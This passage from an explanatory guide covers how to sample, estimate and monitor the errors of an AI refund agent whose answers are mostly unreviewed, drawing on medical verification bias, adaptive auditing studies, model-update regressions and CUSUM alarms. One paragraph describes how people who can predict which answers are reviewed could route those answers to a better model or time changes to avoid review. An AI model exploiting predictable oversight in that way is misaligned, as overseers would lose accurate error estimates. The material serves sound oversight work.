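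Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks the systems should meet standards like those for human doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. Utah is considering a similar option, described in its slides, that would combine training evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. The residency would need a pass mark, which Doctronic's agreement doesn't have.

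## Choosing the sample and counting the output nobody reviewed

In the last phase of Doctronic's pilot, physicians will read only 5–10% of the AI's renewals, leaving at least 90% unreviewed. The retailer will review a similarly small share of its refund agent's answers if the agent passes its remaining tests. Some of the unread answers will be wrong, and the retailer won't know which, but it can estimate how many if it properly chooses which answers to read.

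### Estimating the errors in unread answers

Suppose the agent gives 10,000 answers over ten weeks. The clerks read 500 of them, chosen at random, and find 5 errors, so the error rate among the answers they read is 1%. If a manager divided the 5 errors by all 10,000 answers, the reported rate would be 0.05%, but that would treat all 9,500 unread answers as correct.

Because the software chose the 500 at random, the unread answers should have about the same error rate. At 1%, the retailer should expect about 95 errors in the 9,500 unread answers, besides the 5 that the clerks corrected. This estimate is uncertain because the sample contained only 5 errors. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%, or from about 31 to 220 errors in the unread answers. At $40 each, those errors would cost between $1,200 and $8,800, with a best estimate of $3,800. If the clerks miss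 a fifth of the errors in the answers they read, these estimates all rise by a quarter.

### Why an absence of complaints proves little

Barratt might object that 95 wrong answers would have led to complaints, but that depends on how often customers complain about a wrong answer. If a share *q* of wrong answers leads to a complaint, then by a version of the rule of three, hearing no complaints gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 ÷ *q* wrong answers. If one wrong answer in ten leads to a complaint, the bound is about 30. If only one in fifty does, the bound is about 150, and an agent that gave 95 wrong answers would have a 15% chance of causing no complaints.

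The retailer can estimate *q* when clerks review answers after they have gone out. For each error they find, the clerks can check whether the customer had already complained. Five errors are too few for a useful estimate, but a year's worth might be enough. The retailer should estimate *q* separately for refusals and overpayments, since overpaid customers have little reason to complain.

Medical researchers use the term verification bias for the mistake of judging a test mainly by the cases it picks out. In prostate cancer screening, doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold, so they have little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. Leaving out patients whose results weren't verified makes a test look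 better at finding disease than it is, and worse at identifying healthy people, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*.

The retailer would have this problem if an AI first reader flagged suspicious answers and the clerks read only those. Suppose it flags 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, and 100 of those are wrong, along with 90 of the 9,000 it didn't flag. The first reader catches 100 of the 190 errors, or 53%, but the clerks would see only those 100 and might conclude that it catches everything.

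Trained researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Sometimes researchers use a weaker check for the patients who seem healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the definitive test. The researchers checked the other 74 by watching for later signs of a clot, much as a retailer might wait for complaints.

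Research on automated decisions faces a related difficulty called the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), which introduced the term, uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company knew which borrowers had repaid, but not whether the applicants it had rejected would have. This made it hard to judge an AI system that would have accepted some of those applicants.

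D'Amour explains an honest way to handle missing outcomes, which is to calculate the result twice, first assuming that all the unknown cases turned out well and then that they all turned out badly. If the retailer's clerks had picked their own 500 answers, this method would put the agent's error rate between 0.05% and 95.05%. The manager's figure of 0.05% is therefore the lowest rate the evidence allows. Random selection makes the much narrower range of 0.3% to 2.3% possible.

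The retailer is better placed than the court or the lender, because it can usually find out whether an unread answer was right by paying a clerk $1.25 to read it. But if the agent refuses a refund because it suspects fraud, for example, the order record may not show whether the customer was honest.

### Random and targeted samples

A random sample contains mostly correct answers, so it is an inefficient way to find errors. The retailer could instead review answers that seem risky, such as large refunds, unusual requests or anything the first reader flags. This prevents more losses per hour of review, but it doesn't directly show how often the agent is wrong.

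The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit for this reason. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that the IRS's operational audits aim to collect unpaid tax, while a separate programme audits a random sample to estimate overall non-compliance. The random audits also help train the models that predict which returns are risky. Critics say random audits burden honest taxpayers and neglect areas where non-compliance is already known. The objection about burden is weaker at the retailer, where an unnecessary check on a refund answer takes up only the clerk's time.

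The retailer can combine both kinds of review if it weights the results. For example, the clerks could divide their 500 reviews between flagged and unflagged answers, choosing at random within each group.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Found wrong | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Error rate in the reviewed answers | 10% | 1% | 6.4% |
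| Estimated errors in the whole group | 100 | 90 | 190 |

The pooled figure of 6.4% is far too high, because the clerks read 30% of the flagged answers and only about 2% of the others. The correct estimate applies each group's error rate to the whole of that group:

estimated error rate = (1,000 × 10% + 9,000 × 1%) ÷ 10,000 = 1.9%

You can also get this result by counting how many answers each reviewed one represents. Each reviewed answer represents about 3.3 answers if it was flagged and 45 if it wasn't, so the 30 errors found in flagged answers represent 100 errors, and the 2 found in unflagged answers represent 90.

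Nearly half of the estimated errors are therefore extrapolated from two observations. The 95% interval for the unflagged group is about 0.1% to 3.6%, or 11 to 321 errors, so the first reader might be catching anywhere from 24% to 90% of all errors. The prostate study's title refers to the same weakness in medicine, where the usual corrections for verification bias are inadequate when a test misses few cases.

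How the clerks should divide their time depends on whether they want to find errors or measure them. The table compares four ways to allocate 500 reviews, using the error rates above.

| Reviews | Errors found, on average | Margin of error on the 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from all answers at random | 10 | ±1.2 points |
| 300 flagged, 200 unflagged | 32 | ±1.3 points |
| 125 flagged, 375 unflagged | 16 | ±1.0 point |
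| 500 flagged, none unflagged | 50 | No estimate possible |

The split of 300 and 200 finds three times as many errors as a plain random sample but measures the error rate slightly less precisely. The most precise split, 125 and 375, follows Neyman allocation, which gives each group reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its results vary. A plain random sample would need about 650 reviews to be equally precise.

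Reading only flagged answers finds the most errors, but the clerks would never see a fault that the first reader didn't recognise. The retailer should therefore keep its weekly schedule of 38 random answers of each type and have the clerks read flagged answers in addition. Reading twenty flagged answers a week would take another hour.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

A sample is random only if nobody can influence or predict what goes into it. Clerks who choose which answers to review may prefer short, simple requests, or may look for answers likely to be wrong. Fixed patterns are risky too, because clerks who always read only Friday's answers will miss a fault that affects only the weekend backlog the agent clears on Mondays.

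People who know which answers will be reviewed can also treat those answers differently. A supplier could send them to a better and more expensive model, or a developer could test a change on days when nobody is reviewing. It is safest for the software to draw the sample after the agent has finished each answer and, if a reviewer has to approve it, before it goes out. The agent, its supplier and its developer shouldn't be able to see which answers are drawn.

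The retailer should also record each answer's chance of selection, because the weights depend on it. No answer's chance should be zero. Very small chances are also a problem, because one wrong answer that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 errors in the estimate.

Someone has to read every answer the software chooses. Suppose the clerks run out of time and skip 50 of the 500, mostly long disputes. They find 5 errors in the 450 they read, or 1.1%. If a tenth of the skipped answers were also wrong, the true count would be 10 in 500, or 2%. The clerks should finish the difficult answers later instead of replacing them with easier ones.

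### Letting earlier results guide the next review

A clerk who finds two errors in requests about lamps will want to read more requests about lamps. This is a good way to find faults, but it breaks the assumptions of ordinary statistics, because earlier results determine what the clerk reads and when the clerk stops. Two papers from 2026 offer methods that allow for this, one for finding weak spots and the other for estimating an average.

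*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a series of bets against the claim that an AI system performs acceptably on every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1, picks a group that looks weak, and bets that the system will do worse there than the claim allows. The odds are fair if the group only just meets the standard, so the auditor can't expect to make money if the claim is true. In that case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however the auditor chooses cases and whenever they stop, so an auditor who reaches $20 can reject the claim.

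For example, suppose the claim is that accuracy is at least 83%, and the auditor suspects that one group is at 60%. Each correct answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.60 ÷ 0.83, or 0.72, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.40 ÷ 0.17, or 2.35. If the auditor is right about the group, reaching $20 will take about 20 answers on average.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Experts had already checked 81 notes in 28 categories, and the system agreed with them 88% of the time. An organisation that looked only at that overall figure would have missed that agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories and was below the 83% standard in 11 of them. The system did worst at identifying high-priority patients, who include homeless people ready to leave hospital and people at risk of abuse.

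The auditor in the experiment was a program that used each result to choose which notes to check next. It came to focus on the weak categories, even though they weren't identified in advance. Its best version exposed the problem with fewer notes than audits with fixed sampling plans. The paper reports that the method can sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. In simulations, audits with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness.

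For refunds, the method can show whether a weak group exists, but it can't estimate the agent's overall error rate because it deliberately looks for difficult cases. In the experiments, a group had to include at least 5% of cases to count, and each of the 28 categories made up less than 4%, so no single category was large enough. A pass also depends on how good the auditor is at finding faults, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a pass from a weak auditor doesn't prove a system is reliable. They haven't yet tested the method with human auditors.

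Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, want to estimate an average, such as the share of answers that people would judge correct. AI judges assess every item, people check a few, and the method uses the human results to correct the AI ones. It works roughly as follows:

1. People check items at random until there are at least 30 human judgements.
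2. The software learns from these which kinds of item have human judgements that are hard to predict.
3. It gives those items a higher chance of selection, but every item keeps some chance.
4. It weights each human judgement by the chance that item had, and uses the AI judgements to make the estimate more precise.
5. It updates the range around the estimate continuously, and people can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough.

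In one test, the researchers estimated how often an AI model agreed with people about which of two chatbot replies was better. Their method needed about 870 human judgements to narrow the estimate to a range ten percentage points wide, 21% fewer than the best alternative method, which needed about 1,100. Across the tests, the reduction was roughly 10–25%.

Most of the benefit may come from the calculation done after the items are chosen, rather than from how they are chosen. In simulated data, choosing items adaptively saved only 10.4% compared with choosing them at random and doing the same calculation. When items were chosen at random for both methods, the new calculation saved 36% compared with a standard one. Sending people the items on which AI judges disagreed did markedly worse than random selection. A judge that is always wrong about one type of request will cause a lot of disagreement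 there, even if a person's verdict is easy to predict.

The estimate is valid even if the AI judges are inaccurate, though inaccuracy reduces the savings. But Gao and colleagues assume that the mix of items stays stable and that people's judgements contain no errors, and the retailer can't count on either. Their three real datasets also had averages between about 52% and 62%. A range several points wide is useful for averages like those, but not for an agent that is wrong 1% of the time.

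At $1.25 a review, avoiding 230 reviews saves about $290, probably less than a statistician would charge to set the method up. The retailer can get some of the same benefit by dividing its answers into flagged and unflagged groups. A hospital that pays doctors to review thousands of cases has more reason to try the full method.

### Deloitte's reports for Australian governments

Errors in unchecked work sometimes surface only when an outsider happens to look. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Near the end of the review, Deloitte's staff used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The published report cited academic works that don't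 exist and included an invented quotation from the court's judgment, according to Region.

Deloitte's own team should have caught these errors. In a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte says it had trained the team to check AI output against source materials. The team reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors. DEWR also had a chance to notice. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that three days before the report was due, someone listed broken links in the footnotes as a formatting problem. Looking up the sources would have shown whether the links were only mistyped.

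The errors came to light because a welfare academic contacted a journalist, according to a media enquiry in DEWR's emails. The Australian Financial Review put questions to Deloitte on 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on the report. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, a figure the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) attributes to a Senate hearing. The refund was about 22% of the contract's value. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR in a letter dated 14 October. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), a corrected report appeared on 3 October, and DEWR replaced it in February 2026 to make further corrections.

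A small random check would probably have exposed the problem. Suppose a report has 140 references and 14 of them are wrong. Looking up 20 at random takes an hour at three minutes each, and has about a 90% chance of turning up at least one bad reference, which would be reason enough to check the rest.

Deloitte had similar trouble in October 2026 with an A$166,000 report for Western Australia on merging three universities. Critics, first on Reddit, found made-up references (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Deloitte called these mistakes minor, and the state ordered a corrected version. Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. Deloitte had disclosed using AI for research, summaries and proofreading, so it isn't clear that AI caused the wrong sums. The government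 said it had been told that the errors didn't affect the findings, but it still asked for a quick refund.

People in these cases used AI as a writing aid, not necessarily as an agent, and had done at least some checking. But both reports were public, so outsiders could look up the references and add up the costs. A customer asking for a refund can't see the order record or the answers other customers received, so the retailer has even less reason to expect outsiders to find its errors.

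### Three labels for every answer

The retailer's records should make clear which answers a person has checked. Labels such as "completed" or "approved" don't do this, because software may apply them to answers that nobody has read. Three labels are enough:

| Label | Meaning | Answers in the ten-week example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and correct | A person read the answer and found no error | 495 |
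| Reviewed and corrected | A person found an error, and someone put it right | 5 |
| Not reviewed | No person has judged the answer, even if an AI model has | 9,500 |

If a clerk finds an error that nobody can fix, such as an overpayment the customer won't return, the record should note the loss beside the "corrected" label.

The record also needs the reason for each review, such as random selection, a flag or a complaint. Suppose complaints lead the clerks to 12 more errors among the 9,500 unread answers. The clerks correct them and change their labels, but leave them out of the random sample, so the estimated error rate stays at 1%. The estimate of undiscovered errors falls from 95 to 83.

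These labels matter most when someone reuses old answers. The retailer should use only reviewed answers from last year to test a new agent or to give it examples. Otherwise, about 1 in every 100 of those answers may be wrong. The new agent could learn from the wrong answers, and a test could mark it down for answering those requests correctly.

Barratt's summary for the ten weeks could then read: "Clerks reviewed 500 of 10,000 answers at random and corrected 5. We estimate that about 95 of the other 9,500 are wrong, and the number could be anywhere from 31 to 220."

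## When to increase review again

Barratt's summary describes the agent as it was during those ten weeks. If Novak installs a new model the following Monday, the estimate of 95 unnoticed errors still holds for that period, but nobody knows how often the agent is wrong now.

A track record applies to one setup: the model, its instructions, its tools and data sources, the task and the kind of user. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds less visible parts, such as the software that filters requests or routes them to different models. Users matter because one group may trigger a fault far more often than another group using identical software. Zhao also distinguishes changes in the service from changes in how people judge its outputs. If the retailer hires a stricter clerk, the recorded error rate will rise even though the agent is no worse.

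The record should therefore name the versions and dates it covers. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company accepts one version of a billing-support system for a stated period only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%.

### Events that weaken the record

The shares in this table are judgments, and an organisation with more at stake might choose lower ones.

| Event | How much of the record carries over | Review afterwards |
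|---|---|---|
| New model version | At most a fifth, and only after a good side-by-side test | Everything, until the combined evidence meets the limit |
| Edited instructions | About half after a good side-by-side test, otherwise none | Everything for the first 300 answers |
| New tool or permission | Most of it where the agent doesn't use the tool, none where it does | Approval of every answer that uses the tool |
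| New type of request | All of it for the old types, none for the new one | Everything of the new type |
| Change upstream, such as a new order form | Most of it for requests the change doesn't touch, little for the rest | Everything the change touches |
| Serious error | All of it, with the error included, until someone fixes the fault. None for that type of request afterwards | Everything of that type |
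| New owner | All of it | One step higher for four weeks, so that the new owner sees more of the work |

A new model version starts with little trust because even a better model can fail where its predecessor succeeded. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to small, freely downloadable models. All six raised average accuracy. But on one set of programming problems, the five more typical updates each broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 solutions that the old version had got right. The researchers also tested warning signs for which answers an update would break, and none worked for every task and update.

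Updates can also make a model worse on average at a particular job. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade the relevance of search results, and kept the instructions the same while swapping in newer versions. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset. With a second, more structured set of instructions, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. The retailer therefore can't judge from general test scores whether a new model will follow the existing instructions well.

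IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review of the agent, and matching the depth of the review to the risk. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes such as "prompt refinements" and a full governance review for model updates. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a small edit can have a large effect. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent that limited the length of its messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company removed the instruction four days after release, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the agent's instructions.

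### Discounting old evidence

After a change, an organisation may make the mistake of either keeping the whole record or discarding it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise both habits in the testing of self-driving cars, because keeping everything leads to overconfidence and discarding everything wastes evidence that was expensive to collect.

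A compromise is to count the old answers at a reduced weight. Suppose the agent gave 500 clean answers before an update. If its error rate is *e*, the chance of that record is (1 − *e*)^500. Statisticians can discount old data by raising this chance to a power between 0 and 1, a method called the power prior, which Neuenschwander, Branson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A note on the power prior*, discuss for clinical trials. With a power of 0.2,

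((1 − *e*)^500)^0.2 = (1 − *e*)^100

The 500 old answers now count as 100, so by the rule of three the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.6% to 3%. New answers count in full. If the clerks then check 150 answers from the updated agent and find no errors, the total is 250 and the bound falls to 1.2%. The 150 new answers alone would give a bound of 2%.

Old errors are discounted in the same way. The refund agent's test on change-of-mind requests had 11 errors in 3,000 answers, which count as 2.2 errors in 600 at a 20% weight. Allowing for an 80% catch rate, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.8% to about 1.4%. Barratt can accept only 1.25% with a 25% review rate, so the updated agent has to go back to full review. If the clerks read 300 of its answers and find one error, the bound falls to about 1.1%. Without the old record, they would have to read about 475 answers and find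 only one error to get below 1.25%.

The 20% figure is a judgment. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, a 2007 engineering paper, argues that only experts can assess how a change will affect a system's reliability, and that uncertainty about the change often outweighs the information in the old data. Discounting gives a clean old record less weight but still counts it as evidence that the new version is reliable. If the new version is wrong 5% of the time, 500 clean answers from the old one are misleading at any weight above zero.

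Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under their cautious method, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for only about 120 summer ones, a weight of 12%, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car's software stays the same, so a weight of 20% for a new model is rather generous without some direct evidence that the model is as good as the old one.

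### Comparing the old and new versions

A side-by-side test can provide that evidence. The retailer gives both versions the same 500 past requests, with payments switched off and the order records restored to their original state. Software compares the decisions, the rules applied and the amounts, and a clerk reads both answers when any of these differ. The clerk also reads a few dozen matching pairs, since a reply can contain a false promise even when the refund is correct.

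The most important figure is the number of requests that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. If there are none in 500, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the share of requests that the update breaks, so the new version's error rate can be at most 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's. If there are six, the upper bound is 2.4 points, and the old record should get no weight. Barratt could decide before the test to give the old record 20% weight if there are no new errors, 10% if there are one or two, and none if there are more.

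The retailer can then introduce the new version gradually. For two weeks, it could send the new version a random 150 of the 750 weekly change-of-mind requests and have the clerks approve every answer. The old version would handle the other 600, and clerks would review the usual 25% of its answers. This would produce the 300 new answers and add about five and a half hours of reading a week, and a bad update would affect only a fifth of these customers.

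GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, also limited its rollout of coding agents by user and by system. According to IMDA, it began with its own employees and low-risk systems, and didn't let the agents connect to outside tools. During that phase, it built the logging and controls for the next one, which will add developers at other agencies and then contractors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more formal staged rollout for self-driving cars, which ties each stage to a cautious estimate of how long the car will run without failure.

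### Noticing a decline that nobody announced

A retailer that buys its agent may not hear about every change to it, and even the supplier may not know when something has gone wrong. In March 2026, a bug in Anthropic's coding agent began deleting the agent's record of its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Users complained, but at first the company found it hard to distinguish their complaints from normal variation. One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 session files showing that the agent had started doing less research before editing code (InfoQ, 2026).

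The retailer can look for a decline in the errors its clerks find each week. The difficulty is that two errors in a week may be bad luck, while a slow rise may never produce an alarming week. The CUSUM method, short for "cumulative sum", deals with this by keeping a running total of errors above the expected level. For change-of-mind requests, it could work like this:

1. The total starts at 0.
2. Each randomly chosen answer that a clerk reads subtracts 0.01.
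3. Each error the clerk finds adds 1.
4. The total never falls below 0.
5. When the total reaches 2, the alarm sounds.

Suppose the total is 0 when a clerk finds an error, which raises it to 0.99. Thirty correct answers reduce it to 0.69, and a second error raises it to 1.68. After 50 more correct answers it is 1.18, and a third error raises it to 2.17 and sets off the alarm.

The 0.01 comes from a standard formula. If reviewers find errors in a share *p*₀ of answers when the agent is working normally, and *p*₁ is the share the retailer wants to detect, then

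score for an error = ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀)

score for a correct answer = ln((1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀))

The agent is normally wrong about 0.5% of the time, so clerks who catch 80% of errors find them in 0.4% of answers. If Barratt wants to know when the true rate reaches 2.5%, *p*₁ is 2%. The scores are then 1.61 and −0.016, or roughly 1 and −0.01 after dividing both by 1.6.

The total stops at zero because a good run can otherwise hide a bad one, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) explains. Without that floor, a thousand correct answers would take the total to −10, and the agent could then make many mistakes before anyone noticed.

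A lower limit detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. The table assumes that the clerks read 188 change-of-mind answers a week.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise from 0.5% to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 answers (5 weeks) | 108 answers (3 working days) |
| 2 | 4,600 answers (25 weeks) | 184 answers (1 week) |
| 3 | 23,000 answers (2.4 years) | 277 answers (1½ weeks) |

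With a limit of 2, Barratt would investigate about two false alarms a year. A limit of 3 would avoid most of them, but about seven more wrong answers would go uncorrected in each real decline, costing roughly $300. Either limit is defensible. At the 5% review rate, where the clerks read only 38 of these answers a week, Barratt would need about five weeks to detect the same decline with a limit of 2. It might then prefer a limit of 1, which would shorten detection to about three weeks and produce a false alarm every six months.

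Smaller declines take longer to detect. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) applied the method to a Bristol hospital's records of newborns in poor condition. Among first-time mothers the normal rate was 0.6%, and the researchers wanted to detect a 50% rise in the odds. With the lower of two limits, a false alarm would occur every 1,730 births on average, and a real rise would take 710 births to detect. With the higher limit, the figures were 4,420 and 1,300 births.

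CUSUM also depends on knowing the normal rate, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes as impractical for the free-form text that AI systems handle. The retailer partly avoids this problem because its clerks mark each answer right or wrong, but it still estimates the normal rate from only 11 errors. If the clerks normally find errors in 0.5% of answers instead of 0.4%, a limit of 2 gives a false alarm every 2,650 answers, not every 4,600. The total also stays low if the clerks start missing more errors, so the retailer has to keep planting known errors.

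### What to do when a sampled answer is wrong

Suppose the clerks are reading 10% of change-of-mind answers when one of them finds that the agent has refused a refund because the request came too late. The parcel arrived on 5 November, but the agent read the date as 11 May. The clerk corrects the answer and tells Barratt.

Barratt first has to decide whether to stop the agent or restrict it. Since the fault seems to affect only refusals for lateness, the software can hold those for a clerk's approval while the agent continues with everything else. If nobody could tell which answers were affected, Barratt would have to suspend the agent or have the clerks approve all its answers. IMDA likewise suggests pausing an agent after a high-priority alert and leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review.

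Novak then looks for the cause by running the same request several times on a copy of the agent. If it fails every time, something specific is probably wrong, whereas a fault that appears once in twenty attempts will be harder to trace. The request fails every time, because the delivery company switched ten days ago to putting the day before the month in its dates.

The clerks have read only a tenth of the answers since then, so some of the rest probably contain the same mistake. In a similar situation, US regulations in the eCFR require medical laboratories to recheck earlier work. If a laboratory's check on its equipment fails, it must re-examine every patient result since the last acceptable run. When a patient turns out to have cervical cancer or a serious precursor, the laboratory must also re-examine that patient's normal slides from the previous five years, if it still has them. If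 it finds a significant discrepancy that affects current care, it must notify the patient's physician and issue an amended report.

The retailer can narrow its search because it knows the cause. Its records show 60 refusals for lateness in the ten days, which the clerks can read in three hours. They find that 18 were wrong, and the retailer writes to those customers and pays them about $720 in total. If Novak hadn't found the cause, the clerks could have worked backwards through similar answers to the last one a person had reviewed and found correct. They would have needed to go back further if the oldest answers they read were still wrong, because an intermittent fault could already have existed when the reviewed answer came out correct.

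Finance can add misread dates to the planted errors. The 18 mistakes stay out of the CUSUM total, which counts only randomly chosen answers.

### One error or a pattern

Dodge's original factory plan returns to full inspection after one bad item. An automatic rule like this is quick, and people who benefit from a low review rate can't argue their way out of it. But using it for the refund agent would be expensive. At a 5% review rate, clerks would find an error about every seven weeks even if the agent never got worse. If each error led to another four-week test at full review, the agent would spend more than a third of its time being tested, and each test would cost about $3,600 in extra reading.

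Waiting for a pattern also costs money. At the same review rate, if clerks catch 80% of the wrong answers they review, a new fault produces an average of about 25 wrong answers before a clerk catches one, and another 25 before a clerk catches a second. At $40 per wrong answer, waiting for the second costs about $1,000. The retailer can avoid most of that cost by searching for the same fault after every error. In the example, this search took three hours. The retailer then needs full review only when an error is serious, the fault recurs, or nobody can explain the error.

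| What the clerks find | Who acts, and when | Review of that type of request |
|---|---|---|
| One minor or moderate error | Novak looks for the cause within two working days | Same rate if Novak finds and fixes the cause, otherwise full review |
| The same fault again, or a CUSUM alarm | The software raises the rate automatically by the next working day | Full review |
| One serious error | Barratt or the deputy, the same day | Full review |
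| One critical error | Barratt or the deputy, immediately | None while the agent is off, then full review |

A CUSUM alarm may be false, so someone should check the data first, as Sibanda and Sibanda advise. If two clerks have recorded the same error twice, Barratt can cancel the increase, provided finance agrees. In every row, full review means approval before the answer goes out, because an unexplained fault may still be producing wrong answers.

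Lowering the rate again takes finance's agreement, as before, and a new test, which starts after the fix.
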